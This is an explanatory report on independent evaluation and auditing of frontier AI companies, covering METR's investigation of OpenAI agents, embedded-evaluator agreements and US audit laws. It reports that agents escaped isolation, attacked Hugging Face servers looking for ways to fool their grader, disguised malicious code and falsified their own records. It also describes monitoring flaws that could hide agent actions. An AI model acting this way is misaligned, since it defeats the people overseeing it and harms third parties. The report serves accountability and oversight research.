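In July, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of those then attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the program that would score their work. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate.

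METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The parties agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, from June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's own inquiry, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

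OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and thought, and later received another 200 or so. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full record of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions.

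On a second visit in early August, the investigators tested how complete their evidence was by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for two more days and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search close to the one they had proposed. The investigators estimate that the final set captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

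The random sample was more useful than a longer visit with the original transcripts would have been, because it let the investigators check the company's selection instead of trusting it, much as the backchecks in Gujarat did. OpenAI also deserves some credit for confirming a result that reflected badly on its data and then supplying more data. But the investigators had no right to the fuller set, and a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first visit.

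METR had far too much material to read itself, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so it used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one of them wrote up an incident in which an agent had disguised a malicious code change as a harmless one, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had sometimes misled it deliberately.

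This resembles the worst case in the tunnel example, where the outsider shares the insider's bias and makes the same errors. The three investigators were independent of OpenAI, but their main tool was an OpenAI product with some of the faults they were investigating. Using another company's model for part of the analysis might have helped, although OpenAI would have had to allow its confidential transcripts into a rival's system.

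OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report apart from its general scope and terms. The investigators' private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without explanation, and they reported that it had not. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. During these revisions, they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident, and they admit that this affected their judgement calls.

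### Pledges, a contract and an accord

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same day that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both promises went well beyond the terms METR had worked under in the summer.

Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture directly, although it told AFP that the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funds.

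Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group to bring the Claude model to large organisations, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture therefore earns money by helping customers adopt the models that Faculty is supposed to criticise.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, have other significant business with one, or receive payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Apollo's fixed fees would meet the payment condition, and METR's policy is stricter than the signatories asked.

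Accenture's size may offer some protection. It has thousands of other clients, so losing Anthropic would hurt it much less than it would hurt a small evaluator. Pham-Kanter's results on drug advisers suggest that this sort of independence helps somewhat. But large audit firms have also failed when their clients were valuable, and Accenture could lose more than an evaluation fee, because Anthropic, if annoyed, might choose a different consultancy to help sell Claude.

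At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that made independent evaluation one of four safety measures. Trump has called it "morally binding". The accord set no rules for how companies should conduct the evaluations, which left the details to private negotiation.

### Who approves the text

Reuters reported on those negotiations in October. Two people familiar with them said that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

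AI companies reasonably worry about secrets, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could save a competitor a great deal of money with even a careless remark. But the details a company wants to protect are often the ones readers need to judge a risk. For example, if an evaluator concludes that a training method rewards deception, the evidence may be a description of that method.

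An evaluator who works for several companies depends less on each of them and can notice when one is doing worse than the others. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would remove these advantages and make them more like the FDA advisers who had ties only to the sponsor.

Anthropic told Reuters that the claim that it wanted significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

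Under Anthropic's distinction, the evaluators who know the company least have the least freedom. This is partly reasonable, because they are more likely to make mistakes or reveal something by accident. However, the company has also had the least time to influence them. A new firm that wants to become a trusted one also has a reason to make its first reports agreeable.

### Three dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

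Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. He says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and argues that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said evaluators were still bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. In his newsletter, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Balesni as saying he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

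The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, and an employee can believe that a disclosure was part of the job. Either way, the dismissals could affect evaluations. The August investigators relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain how the data was put together and what might be missing. An employee who saw the company's main contact with evaluators lose his job may now tell evaluators less, even about things the rules allow.

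### Four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may question |
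| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after its main training | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

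OpenAI said that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In October, METR had said that for such work it would ideally want access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions.

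The biggest gap between promise and practice is in evaluators' access to employees. An OpenAI employee can ask any colleague a question and read discussions on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that none of the four evaluators can read Slack and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may propose people to interview, but OpenAI decides. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an engineer could not discuss a concern with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI knowing.

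Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement that only its employees can vouch for. Apollo may, however, reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

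Apollo's past work with OpenAI creates another difficulty, because Apollo may have to judge safeguards it helped to develop or test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that the two have worked together on several studies, including one that tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing models from scheming. This work also gives Apollo's six staff a good understanding of OpenAI's methods.

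Transluce negotiated some of the better protections. It is taking no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. It will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements with OpenAI's managers to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee is part of OpenAI's structure, so it is no substitute for an outside regulator, but it ranks above the managers whose work is under review.

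OpenAI can, however, vet every member of Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats such powers as evidence that the reviews are not truly independent. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. A company that lets outsiders handle its most sensitive systems needs to screen them, but it could use security as a pretext for rejecting its toughest critics, and nobody outside would know unless evaluators published the refusals.

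Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will use their software to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives, and says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but it will probably do less to inform the public because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

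None of the four agreements gives an evaluator the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Mowshowitz considers such checks the main purpose of an embedded evaluator, although he thinks all four projects are worth doing. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

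By early December, complaints were coming from inside the programme as well. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that account is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer the questions it set out to study. The complaint is also encouraging, because Apollo criticised its host in public while the pilot was still in progress.

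These stays are much shorter than those of the resident bank examiners, who could spend years inside one bank. Evaluators have less time to grow attached to the company, but they also have only six weeks to learn how a large AI developer works. For now, the risk that they understand too little is probably greater than the risk that they grow too attached.

### What the evaluators found

The clearest successes have come from security tests. US government testers at CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. A METR staff member found several new weaknesses during a three-week test of part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR published the results in March 2026.

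METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11, with one researcher each. They found several new flaws in the company's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes these findings and the terms of the exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so they had less freedom in this respect than the Hugging Face investigators working at the company in the same weeks.

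In each of these cases, a few competent outsiders quickly found something that the company's own specialists had missed or not yet reached. OpenAI was still expanding its monitoring during the tests, so it might have found some of the flaws later. Security also suits outside review unusually well. A tester who gets past a safeguard can demonstrate it, so the company does not have to trust the tester's general judgement and cannot easily dismiss the result as an outsider's misunderstanding, as the surgeons could with the statistician.

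OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The outside evaluators found errors and probably prompted repairs. It is less clear whether they changed any decision about training or releasing a model. Nobody has tested whether companies now assess themselves more honestly when they expect no outside evaluation.

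OpenAI already knew about the attack and was running its own inquiry, so it is difficult to say which of the August investigation's findings were new to the company. The investigators discovered that the first transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. From the fuller set, they learned that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI drew on the investigation in its own report, and the public got a much more detailed account than it would have had from the company alone.

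METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an outside evaluator can miss. OpenAI had told METR about several incidents in which the model misbehaved, and METR found this reassuring because a company that caught these problems would probably also catch more dangerous ones. But agents at OpenAI had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the attack in July went on for days. These events supported METR's earlier warning that nobody could confirm such reassurance without deep access to the company's internal systems.

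The June evaluation also concerned a model that OpenAI was about to release, but about 95% of the agents in the attack came from a research model that the company never meant to sell. An evaluation before each public release would not have covered that model. Under Transluce's November agreement, an evaluator could examine such a model and report to the board's committee, but could not publish the results.

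Evaluators may also have seen only a small part of the problem. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that figure. The August investigators could not have checked it, because they had agreed not to ask whether the attack was part of a pattern.

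## Audit rules and designs for AI developers

In a frontier AI audit, a third party uses non-public information to check a leading developer's safety and security claims. Such an audit would check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, which OpenAI's four November agreements do not provide for. Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028, California has begun to set rules for auditors, and a bill in Congress would go further than either state.

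### Auditing the company instead of the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most complete design. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by the systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. For each, they would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

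The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. It would therefore have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. Auditors would see training processes and governance records and interview staff.

Audits can differ greatly in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much to rely on a result.

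| Level | What the auditor relies on | What a reader can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if the company's information is accurate | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some trust in the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
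| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect serious deception | The company did not deceive the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company says it monitors everything its internal agents do. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring system and find that it works, but take the company's word that every agent is connected to it. An AAL-2 auditor would look for records of unconnected agents. An auditor could rule out hidden agents only at AAL-4. The two upper levels are not yet possible, so even a favourable audit leaves open the chance that the company concealed something.

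Each audit finding would state the conditions under which it held, and would lapse when a key condition changed, for example after a major update to a model. Auditors would do occasional deep reviews, with extra ones after new releases or serious incidents, and use automated monitoring in between.

The design assumes that companies may still hire their own auditors, but on standard terms that stop them from shopping for a lenient one. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people moving between the industry and audit work would face a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version.

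Disclosure alone can make an adviser more biased, as the coin-jar experiments showed. A waiting period addresses the conflict of interest more directly, because it delays any reward for favouring a future employer. The most promising proposal may be an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It is modelled on the board that inspects American accountants.

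The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and a company that insures AI risks. Such organisations would gain work if audits became compulsory, and they know more than almost anyone about how to do them. Professions are usually in this position when they claim a jurisdiction, Abbott's term for control over an area of work. Governments therefore have a reason to keep the final say over standards and accreditation.

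### Auditors who own shares

Rules about fees do not address equity that an auditor already owns. Many of the people qualified to assess AI companies may have worked for them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees usually cannot cash out their equity until after a certain period. An auditor may therefore have a large stake in the company under review and be unable to sell it.

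A hypothetical auditor who left a developer two years ago still holds $2 million of its shares. If a harsh report would lower the company's value by 5%, publishing it would cost the auditor $100,000, regardless of who pays the audit fee. Barring the auditor from auditing the former employer would remove only part of the conflict, because a harsh report on a rival could raise the value of the auditor's shares.

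Excluding everyone with shares in any leading developer would solve this but would leave fewer people who know how these companies work. Apollo's rule, which bars staff from evaluating a company they have a financial interest in, is a reasonable minimum. A regulator could also ask developers to let departing staff sell their shares early if they go into auditing, though the developer would then be doing its future auditors a favor.

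### What the industry proposes

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes its members' practice in a report on third-party assessment (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). According to the report, outside assessors can confirm a developer's own evaluations, test its safety claims by different methods, or supply skills and staff that the company lacks. Developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deep the assessments should go. The Forum considers outside assessments a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it.

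An assessor who fills a gap in the company's staff is a useful contractor but does little to check the company. The other two functions are closer to outside review, and the report is most valuable on confirmation. To confirm a result, an assessor can rerun the developer's evaluation, usually focusing on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a danger threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these reruns often reveal subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in the original test, hidden biases in the scoring, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

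Having a second tester repeat the first tester's work is the closest thing in AI to Gujarat's backchecks, but it is harder to use against a dishonest reviewer. A model may answer the same question differently the second time, and the second tester often lacks a near-identical version of the model and a full record of the first test. If the two results differ, the first tester can plausibly blame chance.

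Companies could also rely more on internal auditors, employees who examine the company's controls and report to the board instead of to the managers they check. They can see almost everything, and trade secrets stay within the company. But the company appoints them, pays them and decides whether anyone outside reads their reports, and they may own its shares. Based on Kofman and Lawarree's model, they may be best used for routine checks, with random outside audits to make collusion risky. Internal auditors could also follow up on an outside auditor's recommendations during the rest of the year.

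### A pooled fund and licensed overseers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies no longer choose or directly pay their assessors. Developers would instead pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie calculate that a top company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American corporation. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and those who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

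Of the proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform. Its weakness is that companies would not have to contribute. The suggested first funder is the Frontier Model Forum, so the fund would begin with a few members who could all stop paying if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds inspections of American accountants, would remove that threat. The fund would also be small by current standards. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture, four times the top contribution in the plan.

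Dean Ball, an American policy researcher who also contributed to the audit design, would rely on competition between overseers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and supervise several private bodies. A developer that opts in would have one of them certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from some lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

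Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several bodies could try out different technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. But these bodies would also compete on cost, and a developer that wants legal protection has a strong incentive to choose the one that grants it most easily. The plan includes safeguards against this, though much would depend on how strictly the government supervised the bodies. The legal protection would also limit lawsuits, which are themselves a kind of outside review in which the injured party chooses the experts and a court can demand documents.

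### Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of leading AI developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had laws on these companies, but those laws only require developers to describe how they use third parties, which leaves each company to decide whether to use them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

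Under the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law, the developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment may not depend on the results. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the bill leaves undefined. This clearly rules out an auditing firm that owns shares in the developer, but may not rule out a business partner such as Accenture. The audit report must list conflicts of interest among individual members of the audit team, but the bill does not forbid them. A team member with $2 million of the developer's shares could apparently take part if the report disclosed it.

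The auditor would have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer could require auditors to read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It would also have to describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows.

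Illinois officials would also receive the redacted copy. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to see it. Readers and officials therefore cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. The auditor would know, but the company may bind the auditor to confidentiality.

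The audit is also limited in scope. Each company writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the framework covers the required subjects and whether the company follows it, but does not measure the danger itself. A company with a lax danger threshold could therefore pass, while one that once missed its own strict threshold might be criticized.

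### California

California passed two laws on September 9, 2026, but neither requires a developer to commission an audit. The first creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with Californian law. The law's text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines independence more broadly than Illinois does. An auditor may not take a job if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected" to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a relationship. This wording could well exclude a consultancy that sells the developer's products.

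Auditors may not review their own work, so an evaluator that helped build a safeguard could not later audit it. Anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not join the audit team. Team members may not look for a job with the company until their part in the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Removing that wait leaves open the most important route to capture, since an auditor, like the patent examiners, could favour a future employer before moving.

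Licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Those standards are long-established and demanding in many respects, but the exemption would let a profession with its own interest in the new market partly decide what independence requires of its members. Under the law, the audit report goes only to the client, and there is no duty to publish it.

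The second law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to draw up criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". These organizations must be operated and managed independently of the companies they assess. They may charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary.

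Unlike Ball's plan, the law offers developers no immunity. A court may treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit but not as settling it. This keeps the courts as a second check but gives companies less reason to take part. The agency must also set up working groups to help develop the criteria, and these must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what is technically possible, but they work for firms that the criteria will affect.

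Both laws may matter more as preparation for audit requirements than for what they do now. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, called them a first step towards such requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", according to MLex (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on July 23, and it was still there in September.

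 The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of scrutiny.

Large developers would need an annual compliance audit under nearly the same terms as in Illinois, including the same undefined ban on a financial interest. One important difference is that developers that redact a published document would have to send the government an unredacted copy.

The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge both whether the company's framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. It would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a conclusion before officials saw it. This clearly improves on the 2026 agreements.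 King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this arrangement to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of one client. The bill leaves the details to regulations on conflicts of interest and sources of funding. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which examined the Army Corps, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are. Annual reports are a sensible precaution if Olney was right that overseers come to favour the industry's view as they age.

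But the developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed ones. Officials could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which comes close to a backcheck. However, the bill does not require a different verifier to do this, and a verifier that repeats its own work is unlikely to expose its own faults.

The government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, much as Norway's roads authority may have padded its estimates. But the bill also makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence is the main penalty they face.

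A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Few other designs connect a reviewer's finding so directly to an official who can act on it.

### The European Union

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must document external evaluations in their reports on a model's risks, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code requires independent assessments only in certain situations.

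The European Commission also has the power to evaluate models itself, so the developer does not choose the reviewer. Draft rules on this power would let the Commission inspect model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and the systems that run the model, and would give it every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the draft because some risks do not show up when a tester can only send a model questions. The rules would give the Commission the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, but it would still need staff who could use it.

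### Five features compared

The table compares the main designs and laws on five features that affect a reviewer's independence. For the laws, "no" means the text does not require the feature, though regulators could add some of these requirements later.

| Design or law | Someone other than the client appoints | Payment from a pool | Backchecks | Limited tenure | Free publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
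| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard terms to prevent shopping around | To be explored | A body to oversee auditors | Waiting periods between jobs | Summary or redacted version |
| Pooled fund | Yes | Yes | A second person checks the work | Yes, by rotation | Not specified |
| Illinois audit law | No | No | No | No | No; developer redacts and publishes |
| California auditor register | No | No | No | No | No; report goes to the client |
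| California verifier law | No; state approves, client chooses | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | No | No | No | No | No; but government gets an unredacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | No; state licenses, client chooses | No | Partly; officials may order a repeat | No | Partly; officials can review redactions |

The Illinois law and both California laws include none of the five features. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have parts of two, and its annual audits would have none. All of these laws forbid or restrict some conflicts of interest, but they contain few rules about how auditors get and keep work, and they leave the client in charge of appointments. Evidence from factory audits suggests that this control is more damaging than the conflicts of interest.

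Illinois could close some of the gaps at little expense. It could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms while developers continued to pay a fixed fee. It could also have a second firm repeat a few tests from each audit, without telling the first firm which ones.

### Cost, secrets and the supply of auditors

The Frontier Model Forum points out that replicating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. This is a weak objection for the largest companies, because even $50 million a year is 0.05% of the $100 billion that the biggest spenders were investing when Koivula and Tlaie made their proposal. The burden could be heavier for a company that only just meets a law's threshold, which is a reason for the FRONTIER Act's two levels. The demand on staff time may be a more serious problem, since the engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are often those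 who would otherwise be fixing the problems.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. Using AI summaries needs care, because METR's analysis agents at OpenAI tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The comparison with other industries also supports access more than publication. A financial auditor sees nearly everything but publishes little more than an opinion, and a possible buyer publishes nothing. The FRONTIER Act offers a practical answer by letting officials read the unredacted report and decide whether a redaction goes too far.

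The shortage of auditors is the most serious objection. Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the state's register "premature" because, with no objective way to judge auditors, it could lend credibility to bad ones. California's law requires a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but a client may still advertise that its auditor is "registered".

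Supporters can answer that few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, and consortia in which specialists each cover part of an audit. The FRONTIER Act would allow subcontracting, and would require developers to hire a verifier only from one year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client. Illinois has instead set a fixed date. If there are too few competent auditors by January 2028, developers may turn to large accounting and consulting firms that hire technical experts for the job, and the engrossed bill appears to allow this.

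Rotation need not worsen the shortage of auditors, because five firms that audit five developers can swap places every three years. But an auditor who needs six months to understand a company would spend a sixth of each term doing so. Auditors would also take what they know about one company to its rivals, which is what the companies fear. A government that wants rotation will therefore have to settle the rules on secrecy first.
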